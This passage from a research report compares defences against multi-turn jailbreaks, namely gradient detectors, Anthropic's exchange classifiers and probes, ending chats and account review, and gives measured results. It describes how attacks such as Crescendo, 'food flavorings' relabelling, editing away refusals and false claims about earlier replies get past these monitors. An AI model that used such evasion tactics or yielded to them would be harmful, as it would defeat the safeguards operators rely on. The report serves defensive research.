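| Text scored together | Human attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three user messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector did worse when given more of the conversation. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because each harmless message pulls the gradient away from the harmful reference. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, since on Qwen the detector did slightly better with all the messages together, though never much better than guessing.

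The detector did worse than guessing on Crescendo because it rated Crescendo's messages as less harmful than ordinary conversation. The messages were neutral and formal, and the dangerous material typically appeared in the assistant's replies, which this detector doesn't read. The researchers also chose to leave some jailbreak attempts in the WildChat sample, so a few of the apparent false alarms were probably correct.

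The detector's best setting catches 51% of the human-written attacks at a threshold that flags 10% of real conversations. When attacks are rare, a 10% flag rate produces far too many alarms for automatic blocking. The detector also requires access to the model's weights and an extra gradient calculation for each user message. The tests didn't include attackers who try to lower their gradient scores, but Crescendo evaded detection even though it isn't designed to lower them. Gaslighting might be even harder to detect this way, because a claim that the last reply came up blank doesn't resemble a harmful request.

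### Filters that read both sides of the conversation

Anthropic has tested its filters against people who spent many hours trying to get past them. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers to check users' messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

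Separate classifiers can miss a meaning that depends on both sides of the conversation. For example, some testers got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that checked only the reply couldn't identify what the words stood for.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks each reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. They then reduced the compute this takes by screening all traffic with a simple check and sending only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the simple check is a probe that reads activations the model computes anyway.

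Testers tried to find one strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted it as a serious failure if a strategy got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Computing cost, older filters = 100 | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
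|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's reduction in compute is clearer than its gain in security. It had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, whereas at the older filters' rate we would expect nearly four. The difference could be luck, and the tests also differed in their details. But matching the older filters' security with a small fraction of their compute would still be valuable, and Anthropic says the final system needs only roughly 1% extra compute.

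The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe smooths its score over recent tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger an alarm. It also tends to make different mistakes from the classifier, which is why combining it with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Unlike the gradient detector, it reads the assistant's replies and only has to recognise a narrow range of subjects. Both differences probably make detection easier.

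In the trial, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. However, the version of the older filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Average rates can also hide differences between users. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may face more refusals than other users.

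The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in the field. One may still exist. Participants in the testing programme hadn't found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

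The filter can help against both grooming and gaslighting because it checks for prohibited content, regardless of how the user persuaded the model to produce it. But it covers only the four types of weapon. It does not stop a user from talking the model into encouraging self-harm, for instance, and it may not have covered Mindgard's conversation about explosives.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage looks for high-risk subjects, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. A groomer may find it easier to hide an intention than a subject, which favours OpenAI's approach. But that approach would also send a biology student's homework to the second stage, which takes more compute.

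### Ending a chat, starting again and reviewing accounts

Companies can also limit what happens after a suspicious conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats on its consumer products, mainly to protect the models' welfare in case they have any. Claude should end a chat only when the user asks or, as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive conversation have failed. It shouldn't end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

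Letting a model end a conversation is a weak defence against grooming, because grooming often succeeds without an openly harmful request or a series of refusals. The user can also start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message. Editing lets a jailbreaker remove a refusal from the transcript and try another approach, much as attack programs do when they backtrack. When a journalist tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting.

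Making the user start a new chat would remove any context that grooming had built up. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, GPT-4o mini refused almost all requests about illegal activities without the earlier conversation. A new chat is less effective against someone who already knows which messages work, since many successful attacks need only their last few turns. It also frustrates honest users, who lose the context for the novel or programming problem they were working on.

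A new chat could make gaslighting easier, because it removes the transcript that would disprove a false claim about an earlier reply. The model's only defence is then to refuse to act on claims it can't verify.

Account-level review deals with repeated attempts. A company can combine alarms from several of a user's chats, ask staff to examine them, and warn or suspend the user. This could be especially useful alongside a filter, because a jailbreaker who needs thousands of attempts leaves a long record of blocked ones. Review can also reveal a goal that someone has split across chats.

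Account review requires the company to store and link private conversations and to pay people to read some of them. Reviewers may mistake a security researcher or crime writer for an attacker, and a wrongful suspension is worse for the user than one unnecessary refusal. Account review also misses people whose grooming never triggers an alarm.

### How the defences match the two techniques

The table compares the defences for which researchers have measured success rates or detection. It includes Lu and colleagues' activation capping, which keeps a model's activations close to those of its usual assistant character.

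| Defence | Grooming | Gaslighting | Did the test attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | Yes, on small models | Largely untested | To replies, but not specifically to the defence |
| D-Judge | Only when a program relies on a judge | Only when a program relies on a judge | Yes, including attempts to work around rewriting |
| Gradient detection | Poor, especially against Crescendo | Untested | To replies in Crescendo, but not to the detector |
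| Anthropic's exchange classifiers | Yes, for four types of weapon | Should help, for the same subjects | Yes, people tried to defeat the filters |
| Activation capping | Only where persona drift contributes | Only where persona drift contributes | No, the main test used fixed prompts |

Only the tests of D-Judge and Anthropic's filters included attackers deliberately working against the defence. One small change, letting X-Teaming ignore a perfect score, nearly doubled its success rate against D-Judge. The other defences might lose a similar share of their benefit once attackers know how they work. The success rates in these studies come from different models, attacks and judges, so D-Judge's 8.6% doesn't mean it is a better defence than a method with 14.5%.

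Gaslighting has received much less direct testing than grooming. One defence would be to give the model more facts about its own situation. For example, when a filter blocks a reply, the software could add a note to the transcript, so that the model wouldn't have to rely on the user's account of what appeared on the screen. The note would use few tokens, but the model might reveal it and so help a jailbreaker learn what the filter blocks. The note also wouldn't help the model check claims about the user's own device, so the model would still need to refuse dangerous requests when it can't tell whether the user is lying.

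Combining defences helps more when they fail on different conversations. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but close to 10% if they mostly missed the same attacks. The errors of Anthropic's probe and classifier overlap only partly. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge and circuit breakers (extra training that disrupts harmful activations) worked better together than either did alone.
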